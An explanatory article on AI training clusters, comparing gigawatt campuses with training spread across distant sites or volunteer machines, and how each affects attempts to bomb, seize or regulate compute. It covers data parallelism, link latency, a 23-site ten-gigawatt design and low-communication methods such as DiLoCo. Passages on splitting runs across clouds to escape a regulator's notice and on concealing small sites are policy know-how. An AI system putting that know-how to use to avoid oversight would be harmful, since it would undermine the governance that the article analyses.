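# Giant AI training campuses and geographically distributed compute: which is harder to destroy, seize or govern

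## What a training cluster is and how it can be spread out

A training cluster is a large set of computer chips wired together so that they can all work on one AI model at once. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first sold for video games but also suit the arithmetic of AI. People in the field call both the chips and the work they do *compute*. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how to pace AI development, also uses the word for data centers and electricity.

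The leading companies do most of their training on a few very large campuses. A campus is one site of adjoining data center buildings that share power and a fast local network. The biggest now draw around a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Engineers have also learned to split one training run between sites hundreds of kilometers apart and, on a much smaller scale, between machines on different continents with different owners. Whether spreading out a run makes it harder to bomb, confiscate or regulate depends on what the chips have to exchange during training and on who owns them.

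### The training loop

A large language model is at bottom a very long list of numbers, its parameters. Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, put current models at around a trillion parameters, trained on some ten trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). One chip has too little memory for such a model and would take far too long to train it. So many chips share the job, and they go through the same round over and over:

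1. The cluster takes a batch of data, often millions of tokens of text, and deals it out among the chips.
2. Each chip runs its share through the model, compares the model's predictions with the real text, and computes a gradient: the direction in which to change the parameters so that the predictions improve a little.
3. The chips exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every chip changes its parameters according to the average, and the next batch comes in.

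Step 3 is a burden because the gradient has one entry for every parameter, making it as long as the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates about 235,000 rounds for DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters.

*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on two open models, gives unusually full figures for a training run at a single supercomputing center in Switzerland. The larger model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training it took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers), which the developers estimate as about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs. They estimate that the chips used 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which averages a little over two megawatts, while a one-gigawatt campus draws hundreds of times as much.

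Engineers call the scheme in the four steps *data parallelism*. Each chip, or more often each group of chips, holds a full copy of the model, a *replica*, and trains it on its own share of the data. The exchange that brings the replicas back into agreement is called *synchronization*. In an example from *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), a batch takes four seconds to process and the exchange takes one more, so the chips spend a fifth of their time waiting. Good software reduces this waiting by sending the first pieces of the gradient while the chips are still computing the rest.

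Other methods split the model itself. In *pipeline parallelism*, each group of chips holds only some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group. In *tensor parallelism*, several chips share the work of a single layer. *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025) concludes that only data and pipeline parallelism make sense between data centers, because tensor parallelism needs heavy traffic within every layer. Large runs combine all three, using the shortest connections for the kind that communicates most. Each site holds the whole model if the sites use data parallelism between them, but only a slice if they use pipeline parallelism. A slice is worth less to a thief, but the run cannot continue without it.

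Everything so far describes *pretraining*, in which a model learns general knowledge by predicting enormous amounts of existing text. In *reinforcement learning*, which usually comes afterwards, the model produces many answers to a problem, a scoring rule rates them, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Inference* is using the model to answer questions or do other work, without changing its parameters.

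Pretraining and reinforcement learning put very different loads on the network. In pretraining, every pass of data through the model leads to a gradient. In reinforcement learning, Kryś and colleagues note, a model may go through a thousand such passes for each one that computes a gradient, so the machines that generate answers can work for a long time with little to send, though they occasionally need updated parameters. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a setup in which one data center updates the model while a second, with spare chips, generates the answers. Each GPU in the second center initially stood idle for 7.8 seconds while new parameters arrived. When the system instead sent the parameters between the centers once and then copied them locally, the first pair of GPUs waited 2.5 seconds and the others 0.45 seconds.

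### Bandwidth and latency

Two numbers describe a link. *Bandwidth* is how many bits it carries per second. *Latency* is how long a signal takes to cross it, or, in the wording of the US telecommunications regulator, the FCC, the time a packet of data needs to travel from one point on a network to another. Papavasileiou and colleagues combine them in one formula:

time to send a message = (message size ÷ bandwidth) + (distance ÷ signal speed)

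Paying for more or faster fiber reduces the first term. The second has a minimum for any given distance, because light in ordinary glass fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond.

Inside a data center both terms are tiny. NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips, rates each chip of its Rubin generation at 3.6 terabytes per second to the other chips in its rack and 1.6 terabits per second to the wider network (a byte is eight bits). Home connections are much slower. ISPreview's *2025 vs 2024* (2025), which reports data from the testing service Ookla, gives a worldwide median for fixed connections of about 107 megabits per second down and 57 up. Upload speed is the tighter limit, because a replica has to send its gradient out as well as take the others in. One Rubin chip's network link is about 28,000 times as fast as the median upload.

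Most of the intermediate figures in the table come from Chen and colleagues. The table also includes the home connection, and its last column applies the formula to a 100-megabyte message, which is at the top of the range for a single piece of a gradient.

| Link | Bandwidth | Latency | Time for 100 megabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between clusters on one campus | 800 Gb/s per port | up to 0.01 ms | 1 ms |
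| Between campuses up to 40 km apart | 200 Gb/s per port | 0.01–0.2 ms | about 4 ms |
| Within one region of a public cloud | about 11 Gb/s | about 1 ms | about 70 ms |
| Between cloud regions or continents | 1.4–5 Gb/s | 30–100 ms | 0.2–0.7 s |
| Home connection, upload | 0.057 Gb/s | 9 ms to a test server | 14 s |

The first two rows show what the best commercial hardware can do, and a large cluster uses many ports in parallel. The cloud rows are measurements of ordinary rented service, so they understate what a company with its own long-distance fiber could get.

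On slow connections, bandwidth causes nearly all of the delay. Epoch AI calculates that training DeepSeek v3 over home connections with plain data parallelism would take about 5,000 years, with each synchronization lasting eight days. On very fast connections, distance causes most of the delay. At 1.6 terabits per second, a 100-megabyte message takes half a millisecond to send, and a distance of 1,000 kilometers adds 5 milliseconds. Newer methods such as DiLoCo avoid much of this delay by letting replicas train alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges, and training over the internet would be impractical without them.

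### Sites, links and owners

How hard a training run is to destroy, seize or govern depends mostly on how many sites it uses, how fast the links between them are, and how many owners the machines have. These factors tend to be correlated, but they don't have to be.

A *single campus* has one site, the fastest links and one owner. Kryś and colleagues give the example of Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI. *Multi-site training* splits one run across several distant sites under one owner or coordinator, normally over private fiber. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, although OpenAI has not said how far apart the data centers were. Developers usually split a run to get enough electricity, because several places with a few hundred megawatts to spare are easier to find than one with several gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a hypothetical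 ten-gigawatt run over 23 sites in the eastern United States, on a fiber network 4,800 kilometers long. A signal would cross the network in 24 milliseconds.

In *decentralized training*, machines belonging to many owners share a single training run over the internet. The standard example is INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the startup Prime Intellect. The people behind such projects mostly want to widen access to AI and create a counterweight to the big companies, rather than to find more electricity.

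In a mixed case, one owner could put chips in many small sites and connect them with ordinary lines. The network would look like that of a volunteer project, but the owner would still control it. One party could also control a training run without owning the chips. Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for an actor who splits a run into smaller jobs and places them with different cloud companies to avoid a regulator's notice.

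(Many owners with their machines in one building would be a further possibility. They mark it with a question mark and name no example.)

"Distributed" has an older technical sense, training on more than one chip, which now covers every large model. People have also used it interchangeably with "decentralised", so Kryś and colleagues proposed "distributed" for several sites with a central coordinator and "decentralised" for community machines without one. Many writers have not adopted the proposal. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, applies "decentralized" to a company that trains across its own data centers, and Epoch AI does the same with the 23 sites it describes. So the finding that decentralized training is feasible at ten gigawatts applies to a firm that can spend well over a hundred billion dollars on buildings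 and chips, and is very little evidence about what volunteers with one graphics card each could do.

The proposed definition depends on the absence of a coordinator, but Kryś and colleagues acknowledged in mid-2025 that no training protocol was yet fully decentralized. A network may still synchronize through one server, or rely on one organization to assign work and monitor the machines. It is safer to classify networks by their number of owners and check for central control separately in each case.

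### Destroying, seizing and governing

People who say that dispersal makes AI "harder to stop" run together three acts that need different things.

To *destroy* compute is to disable enough chips, power supply or cable that the work stops. The attacker has to know where the targets are and be able to reach them, but it doesn't matter who owns them. How hard this is depends on the number of sites and whether the surviving ones can continue the work.

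To *seize* compute is to take it over in working order. The target may be the chips or a copy of the model's parameters, which fits on a few disks. Seizing either by force means getting into a building and holding it for a while. It is easier for a state with jurisdiction to compel the people who hold the passwords, and a company with 23 sites may have only one such group.

To *govern* compute is to make its owners follow rules, such as reporting large training runs, admitting inspectors and stopping when told to. A regulator can do this without physical control of the buildings, but it has to know who is training what and who should receive its orders. The number of owners therefore matters more than the number of sites.

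If a company moved its training from one campus to the 23 sites of the ten-gigawatt sketch, a military planner would have 23 targets instead of one. Much less would change for a regulator, because the company and its head office would be the same. Epoch AI holds that compute is easy to track both in a few massive data centers and in many smaller but still large ones on dedicated fiber. Transformer reports a similar view from two compute governance researchers, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who say that only around a dozen companies own data centers that could deliver the compute for a frontier model, however they spread it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), however, observes that most monitoring proposals assume large, identifiable central clusters, and calls that assumption increasingly fragile. Spreading out may also make the model easier to steal, because if the sites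 use data parallelism, each holds a complete copy and a thief needs to get into only the least guarded one.

When the machines in a training run have many owners, confiscating one volunteer's machine is easy but yields only that machine. A regulator may find no single party able to stop the run, at least if the project really works without a coordinator. Bombing is hardly practical while the machines sit in homes and rented server rooms across several countries. However, spreading the machines out this way slows training, because it relies on the slowest links in the table.

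## Giant campuses and the private networks that link them

The companies that train frontier models can afford almost any arrangement of buildings and cable, but most still put as many chips as they can in one place, mainly because the chips send each other so much data. Under tensor parallelism, several chips share the work of a single layer and have to exchange results after every one or two matrix multiplications. Another common method, *expert parallelism*, is used for models whose layers contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, only a few of which process any one token. Engineers put different experts on different chips, so every token has to travel to its experts and back in each layer.

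Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* derives a limit from which one can work out what distance would do to such traffic. Take a model with N parameters that trains on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for spending compute well. With batches of B tokens, the run needs 20N ÷ B updates. In each update the chips have to wait for one another about four times per layer, twice on the way forward through the model and twice on the way back. If the run must finish within a time t, the largest possible model has

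N = (t × B) ÷ (80 × number of layers × latency)

Epoch AI estimates that a three-month training run could produce a model of at most 400 trillion parameters, hundreds of times the size of current models, assuming batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds. If the same chips were 1,000 kilometers apart, each signal would take 5 milliseconds and the limit would drop to roughly 700 billion parameters, which is smaller than current models. Both estimates assume links of unlimited bandwidth.

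Large runs therefore nest the methods inside one another. The developers of Falcon-180B, an older open model, split 4,096 GPUs into 64 replicas. Each replica had eight pipeline stages, and eight chips shared the work of each stage. Only the replicas could have run in different cities without much trouble, because they communicated just once per batch. Distance matters even inside a building, so Microsoft puts the racks at its Fairwater data centers on two floors to bring them closer together, as Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure* reports.

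A single campus is also simpler to run. Chips fail throughout a long run, and one crew with one store of spare parts can replace them. Epoch AI points out that every long-distance link adds another possible point of failure, and that with several sites it is harder to schedule the work and to save the state of a run so that it can resume after a fault. A campus can also use any training method that works across distant sites, as well as methods that don't. Current trends toward reinforcement learning and machine-written training data suit spread-out chips, but a company that had built 23 small sites would struggle if the next advance needed heavy communication again.

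### The largest campuses and their share of world compute

Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and its knowledge of how companies build them. It counts buildings less than about 10 kilometers apart as one data center if they share an owner or operator, even if no network connects them. Its main measure is *IT power*, the electrical capacity for the computing hardware alone. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent.

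It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that the conversion compares chips by their peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic, so two sites with the same number of H100-equivalents can still perform differently in practice.

These were the five largest sites by power in November 2026:

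| Campus | Owner (main user) | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon (Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle (OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

SpaceXAI is the current name of Elon Musk's xAI. New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity, because Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips, while Abilene has recent Nvidia chips.

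The ranking of the largest campuses changes from month to month. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, listed New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second at 946 megawatts. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, so nobody outside the companies can be sure which is bigger.

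These sites go up fast. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), workers began clearing land in February 2025, and the first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia processors was running by October. By mid-June 2026 the site had reached 946 megawatts, at an estimated cost of $35.8 billion.

Several companies plan larger campuses. Epoch AI projects 2,263 megawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin in 2028, 1,925 for New Carlisle, 1,750 for OpenAI's site in New Mexico and 1,632 for Meta's Hyperion. Such projections can change a lot. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that on 30 October 2026 the projection for the QTS Cedar Rapids campus in Iowa fell from about 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million.

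Even the largest campus holds only a small part of the world's AI compute. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI compared about 300,000 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle with a world total of 15.7 million, a share of less than 2 percent. That share now looks a little low, because Epoch AI has since estimated that New Carlisle had 470,000 that December, or about 3 percent. By the end of March 2026, the campus had 690,000 out of about 20 million, or 3.4 percent.

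The November total is an extrapolation. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's stock has grown at the same rate since March, about 37 million H100-equivalents were running by the end of November. Colossus 2 would then hold around 4 percent of that stock, and the five campuses in the table would together hold about 13 percent.

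The largest site's share has risen because the record for a single site has grown about 3.3 times a year since August 2024, faster than the total. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, so the share will probably stop rising for a while.

Destroying the world's biggest campus would thus leave about 96 percent of AI compute untouched, but a single company could lose a far larger share of its own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that SpaceXAI used 615,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025. According to Epoch AI's site data, about 560,000 of them, or roughly nine tenths, were at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, both in Memphis. OpenAI used around 1.7 million that month, of which its best-known site, Abilene, had only 250,000. The rest of OpenAI's compute was already spread over many places, mostly in buildings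 that belong to other companies.

Ownership of AI compute is much more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

A giant campus also doesn't imply an equally giant training run, because owners can divide a site among many jobs and customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development. In 2024, most of the research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. One million H100-equivalents could support dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time.

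### What keeps a campus from growing

Electricity is the main limit on the size of a campus. John Ketchum, who heads NextEra, the largest US utility, said in 2024 that some places could readily supply one gigawatt to a data center, but that five would "take some work". Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. Epoch AI, which quotes both men, lists several obstacles.

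A large new customer has to apply for a connection to the grid, and requests for 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process. Colossus 2 went from cleared land to 946 megawatts in less than 16 months because its owner generated its own electricity, using gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. Epoch AI suggests the owner may have put them there because approval was quicker.

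In 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than a gigawatt of off-grid generation, and it treated off-grid plants as a stopgap. *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by the market-data firm Cleanview, now puts Colossus 2's own power capacity at about 1.3 gigawatts, mainly from gas turbines and batteries. So the grid constrains giant campuses less than it seemed to, at least when the owner is willing to buy turbines and can get enough gas to the site.

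Utilities are also cautious about serving one huge customer, because they have to invest in power lines and sign a very large contract. If demand for AI falls or the customer goes bankrupt, the utility has to find someone else to buy all that power. Several customers of a few hundred megawatts each, in different parts of the grid, are much easier to replace. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on larger technology companies to build for them.

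The highest-capacity transmission corridors in the United States carry 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances, so a 10-gigawatt campus on grid power would need new lines almost anywhere. China, India and the European Union have installed high-voltage direct-current lines, some of which carry more than 10 gigawatts.

A large cluster can also disrupt the grid when its load changes by hundreds of megawatts. To limit these swings, Microsoft's Atlanta campus uses on-site energy storage, power limits on the GPUs and software that evens out the workload, Converge Digest reports. The campus relies on an especially dependable grid connection instead of the usual large set of backup generators. Microsoft aims to have power 99.99 percent of the time at the cost of 99.9 percent availability. This saves money, but an attack on the grid alone could stop the campus.

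Smaller sites avoid most of these problems, because utilities build for peak demand and have spare capacity the rest of the year. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the US grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new data centers if their owners agreed to throttle the chips for 22 hours a year.

### A ten-gigawatt run over 23 sites

Epoch AI's 2025 design for a ten-gigawatt training run quantifies this idea. Ten gigawatts was roughly the installed power of all Nvidia's AI chips at the end of 2024. The 99 data centers that Epoch AI covers in late 2026 have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, including overheads, but no single campus comes near ten.

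The design starts from 23 gas plants that Epoch AI picked between Illinois, Pennsylvania and Georgia, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. The largest, Rock Springs in Maryland, generates only 2 percent of the electricity it could in a year. Epoch AI doubts that these particular plants would be available, but uses them to indicate how much spare power the region has.

An attacker could treat the 23 plants as 21 separate sites, because the coordinates in Epoch AI's list place two of the Georgia plants a few hundred meters apart and two in New Jersey about a kilometer apart. The New Jersey pair would be the largest site, with about 9 percent of the power.

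Ten gigawatts would power about 51,000 racks of 72 GPUs, or 3.7 million GPUs, equivalent to about 9 million H100s and six times the computing capacity of Colossus 2. At 30 percent of their peak speed, in line with earlier large runs, they could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI imagines using this compute to train a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, on 2,000 trillion tokens of text.

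The sites use data parallelism, and each takes a share of every batch in proportion to its chips. They have to combine their gradients before the next batch can begin, so everything depends on how long a batch takes. Developers can't simply make batches as large as they like. A bigger batch gives a more exact direction for the update, but beyond a certain size, the *critical batch size*, the extra tokens add very little. Epoch AI puts it at 1.1 billion tokens for this run. From there the time follows:

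- 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion per batch ≈ 1.8 million updates
- 100 days ÷ 1.8 million updates ≈ 4.8 seconds per update

Epoch AI allows synchronization to add at most 5 percent to the length of the run. That leaves about a quarter of a second to add up 72 trillion numbers from each of 23 sites and send the result to every site.

An *all-reduce* adds up numbers held at different sites and gives every site the total. The design uses the ring version, in which each site exchanges data only with its two neighbors. Suppose three sites, A, B and C, each split their gradient into three pieces. A sends its first piece to B, which adds its own first piece and sends the sum to C. C adds its own and then has the total for that piece. The second piece starts at B and the third at C at the same time, so all three links are always busy. After two steps, each site has the total for one piece, and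 after two more, every site has all three totals.

Epoch AI's version sends data around the ring in both directions at once, which halves the load. With M sites, each link then carries (M − 1) ÷ M of a gradient each way, so traffic per link hardly grows as the network adds sites. But every site takes part in every exchange, so if one stops responding, all the others wait.

For 23 sites and 16 bits per number, each link has to carry

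(22 ÷ 23) × 72 trillion × 16 bits ≈ 1.1 petabits

in each direction (a petabit is a million gigabits). At 6 petabits per second this takes about 190 milliseconds. The signal also has to get around 4,800 kilometers of fiber, which adds 24, and the switches along the way add almost nothing. The total is about 220 milliseconds for a batch of nearly five seconds.

Six petabits per second is about 30 times what MAREA, a transatlantic cable, can carry. The hardware at the sites could handle this, since even the smallest site would have network ports for about 44 petabits per second. Laying fiber underground costs about $53,000 per kilometer, and the 120 fiber pairs themselves cost another $6,700 per kilometer, which comes to roughly $290 million for the whole ring. Switches add $120 million, bringing the total to $410 million. That is less than half a percent of the $90 billion that Epoch AI expects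 the data centers to cost, excluding $150 billion for racks.

That budget omits the optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light at each end of a link. At 800 gigabits per channel, the ring would need about 345,000 of them. Even at $10,000 each, a round figure chosen only to test the conclusion, they would cost around $3.5 billion, or 4 percent of construction, so the network would still be a small expense.

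The batch size matters more. DeepSeek v3's developers used batches of at most 63 million tokens. At that size, the ten-gigawatt run would need an update every 0.27 seconds. Five percent of that is 14 milliseconds, which is less than the signal needs to get around the ring, regardless of bandwidth. The design exceeds its 5 percent allowance when batches are smaller than about 110 million tokens.

Epoch AI bases its much higher figure on research by Bergsma and colleagues, who found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data. The hypothetical run uses 135 times as much data as DeepSeek v3. Multiplying DeepSeek's actual batch size by the square root of 135 gives about 730 million tokens, which would require somewhat faster but still feasible links. The design would become unworkable only if the square-root rule were badly wrong.

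A single campus would face a similar problem. Epoch AI's earlier analysis of data movement found that, even on fast local networks, training becomes inefficient above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months, which the ten-gigawatt run exceeds. But that analysis also assumed slower growth in batch size. If batch size instead follows a rule close to the square root, the limit rises to around 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

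Some of the design's assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that sites never compute and communicate at the same time, although good software would hide part of the delay this way. It also uses all the compute for pretraining, when much of it would go to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which are easier to distribute across sites. Finally, it has the sites synchronize after every batch, which the training methods for slow connections make unnecessary.

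Even so, Epoch AI expects companies to build the biggest single campuses they can and to split a training run across sites only when they can't get enough power otherwise. Each additional site adds engineering work, has its own permits and local rules, and needs skilled workers and materials nearby. Fiber that crosses state lines requires more permits. Crusoe, a data center developer, has said that its 1.8-gigawatt campus in Wyoming could grow to ten gigawatts. Above ten gigawatts, though, Epoch AI predicts that companies will prefer a network of sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

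That disperses the compute, but only across a couple of dozen very large targets. Epoch AI briefly considers using more than 1,000 sites and sees little benefit in such small data centers, "except perhaps for concealing them". A company looking for electricity has no reason to pay for concealment, but an owner who feared attack might.

### Plans and completed runs

Google's Gemini 2.5 is the clearest case of a frontier model trained in more than one building. According to Epoch AI, Google split the run by data parallelism across several buildings close to one another. Based on the likely amount of compute, Epoch AI guesses that there were two to four buildings with a combined 20 to 200 megawatts, perhaps all on Google's campus in New Albany, Ohio. If so, the run was technically distributed but still concentrated at a single site that someone could bomb or cut off from power.

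OpenAI's GPT-4.5 may be a better example, but without knowing how far apart its data centers were, we can't say whether a single attack or power failure could have reached all of them.

In a May 2025 test, Nvidia used data parallelism to train a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. The test is good evidence that two sites can stay synchronized at that distance, but much weaker evidence that a company could keep 23 sites synchronized for 100 days.

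Microsoft has gone furthest in building a permanent network. Its Fairwater data center in Atlanta came online in October 2025, and in November the company announced that it had linked the site to another Fairwater in Wisconsin. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts the distance at roughly 700 miles (about 1,100 kilometers), so a signal needs at least 5.6 milliseconds each way. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* describes separate network layers for traffic within a rack, within a site and between sites, a design that follows the nested structure of the training methods.

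Converge Digest reports that Microsoft added more than 120,000 fiber miles across the United States in a year for the longest connections. The industry usually counts each strand in a cable separately. If Microsoft did too, Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt ring would need about six times as many fiber miles.

Microsoft's descriptions of what the network does differ significantly. In *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Alistair Speirs, a general manager at Microsoft, says that training a model now takes more than one site and describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". *Infinite scale* (2025) makes the more modest claim that the network lets Microsoft assign different kinds of work, such as pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data production, to whichever site has GPUs free.

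One site could pretrain a model while another generated training data for it. Both would be supporting one job in Speirs's sense, but they would not have to synchronize every few seconds, as sites would in the ten-gigawatt design. If the second site went offline, the first could keep training until it ran out of data.

In Epoch AI's data, the Wisconsin site still had no working AI chips in late January 2026, more than two months after the announcement, but had about 450,000 H100-equivalents by mid-April. Epoch AI says dates like these could be off by six months either way, so Wisconsin may have had some chips in November. Even so, it is very unlikely that the two sites had shared a frontier run by then.

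No company has publicly confirmed a frontier training run in 2026 that spanned distant sites, though one may have taken place. In June, Epoch AI called multi-campus clusters "uncommon today" and said developers had demonstrated them only below the frontier. Microsoft, which has the most ambitious network linking campuses, is also building a campus in Wisconsin that is the largest on Epoch AI's list of planned sites.

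## How training works over slow connections

A company with its own fiber can have its sites exchange gradients after every batch. Over the public internet, the same exchange would take so long that the chips would do hardly any training. Up to 20 participants at a time trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, over ordinary connections. At 32 bits per parameter, the gradient for a model that size is 2.3 trillion bits, and sending it once over a 100-megabit-per-second line would take almost six and a half hours.

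Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained Covenant-72B on 1.1 trillion tokens. At their average batch size, that takes roughly 165,000 steps, so sending a full gradient after every step would take about 120 years. Epoch AI has calculated that with typical home upload speeds and ten minutes for each exchange, a model could have at most 600 million parameters.

Better connections alone can't close a gap that large. Researchers have made the replicas exchange data less often, send much less each time and keep working during transfers. Some have also split the model across machines so that none has to hold all of it.

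### Training alone between exchanges

The oldest method is *local SGD*, where SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, the simplest form of the usual training loop. Each replica takes H steps on its own, called inner steps. Then all the replicas average their parameters and start again from the average. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea back to 1993. Under the name "federated averaging", it became a way to train models on data that stays on many separate devices.

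Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted the method to language models at Google DeepMind. One round of DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, goes like this:

1. All M replicas start from the same parameters, θ.
2. Each replica takes H inner steps on its own share of the data. It uses AdamW, the most common *optimizer* for language models (an optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the parameters).
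3. Each replica subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. For replica i, the difference is Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The replicas exchange these differences and average them: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M.
5. A second, *outer* optimizer uses Δ to update θ, and every replica continues from the result.

Researchers call Δ the *outer gradient*, because the outer optimizer treats it like an ordinary gradient, although mathematically it usually isn't the gradient of anything. The outer optimizer that worked best was *Nesterov momentum*. It keeps a running total, v, of past outer gradients, in which the older ones gradually fade:

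v(new) = β × v(old) + Δ

θ(new) = θ(old) − α × (Δ + β × v(new))

Here α sets the size of the step and β sets how slowly old outer gradients fade. Charles and colleagues set β to 0.9. If β is 0 and α is 1, the new θ is the average of the replicas, and the method is the same as local SGD.

Suppose a parameter is 5.0 and two replicas move it to 4.8 and 4.6. The outer gradient is the average of the differences, 0.2 and 0.4, which is 0.3. Averaging the replicas would give 4.7. With α at 0.4, β at 0.9 and a running total of 0.1 from earlier rounds, the new total is 0.39 and the parameter moves by 0.26, to 4.74. If the next rounds push in the same direction, the total and the steps both grow.

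The momentum makes a real difference. In a test by Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, removing it from DiLoCo raised the loss from 2.76 to 2.87. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that the developers held back from training, so lower is better.)

An outer gradient has one entry per parameter, so each exchange sends as much data as one in ordinary data parallelism. But replicas exchange only once every H steps, which cuts total traffic by a factor of H. AdamW's internal records, two more numbers per parameter, stay on the replica. Lidin and colleagues set H to 30, which reduces the 165,000 exchanges in the example to 5,500 and the sending time from 120 years to four years.

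Douillard and colleagues first tested DiLoCo on a model with 150 million parameters. They trained it normally for 24,000 steps, then made eight replicas and trained those for another 64,000 steps, synchronizing every 500. The final model had a perplexity of 15.02 (roughly, the number of equally likely options for the next token). A fully synchronized run with the same compute and data needed 500 times more communication and had a slightly worse perplexity of 15.30.

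The synchronized run was at a disadvantage, though, because it used batches eight times the normal size. Using normal batches and eight times as many updates lowered perplexity to 14.72, but training took eight times as long. DiLoCo therefore matched the best that many chips could do in the same time.

DiLoCo still has to send the whole outer gradient all at once. In the Covenant-72B run, 30 inner steps took 20 minutes. If each replica then spent six and a half hours sending the gradient as 32-bit numbers, the chips would be idle 95 percent of the time.

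Methods that reduce communication also help on faster connections. Charles and colleagues simulated training a model the size of DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters. Ordinary data parallelism needed 687 gigabits per second between sites to keep the chips busy 90 percent of the time. DiLoCo needed 41 when the sites synchronized every 100 steps and 13 when they synchronized every 300. The required bandwidth fell by a smaller factor than the number of synchronizations did, presumably because ordinary training already sends much of each gradient while the chips are computing the rest.

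### Exchanging while training continues

In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) divide the model into fragments of three layers each and synchronize one fragment at a time. Each fragment still goes H steps between exchanges. With two fragments and an H of 100, for example, one would synchronize at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the other at 150, 250 and 350. This lowers peak traffic without changing the total. In a 24-layer model, which has eight fragments, each burst is an eighth as large.

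After sending a fragment, a replica also keeps training its own version of it for a few steps instead of waiting for the average. When the average arrives, the replica applies the outer optimizer to the fragment's old shared parameters and blends the result with its local version, for example in equal parts. Delays of up to ten inner steps raised the loss by less than 0.2 percent in a model with 500 million parameters. Douillard and colleagues recommend a delay of at most five steps, because longer delays save hardly any more time.

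This practically removes distance as an obstacle. In a simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model, one training step takes 4.9 seconds, long enough for a signal in fiber to circle the Earth more than 20 times.

The last change is to send each entry of the outer gradient as a 4-bit number. The table gives the simulated bandwidth needed to keep the chips busy 95 percent of the time when training the 100-billion-parameter model with an H of 100. Each row from the third on adds one change to the row above it.

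| Method | Bandwidth between sites |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 391 Gb/s |
| DiLoCo | 49 Gb/s |
| Synchronizing in fragments | 11 Gb/s |
| Training during the exchange | 5.2 Gb/s |
| 4-bit numbers | 1.1 Gb/s |

A data center could easily rent a line of 1.1 gigabits per second, but the median home upload is about 19 times slower.

The bandwidth figures come from a simulator that ignores the network inside each site. Douillard and colleagues measured the effect on the model itself in actual training runs, at a much smaller scale. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens, once with ordinary data parallelism and once with two replicas and all of these changes. Both runs ended with a loss of 2.45, but the ordinary run exchanged 4,418 terabytes and the run with the changes exchanged 11, about 400 times less.

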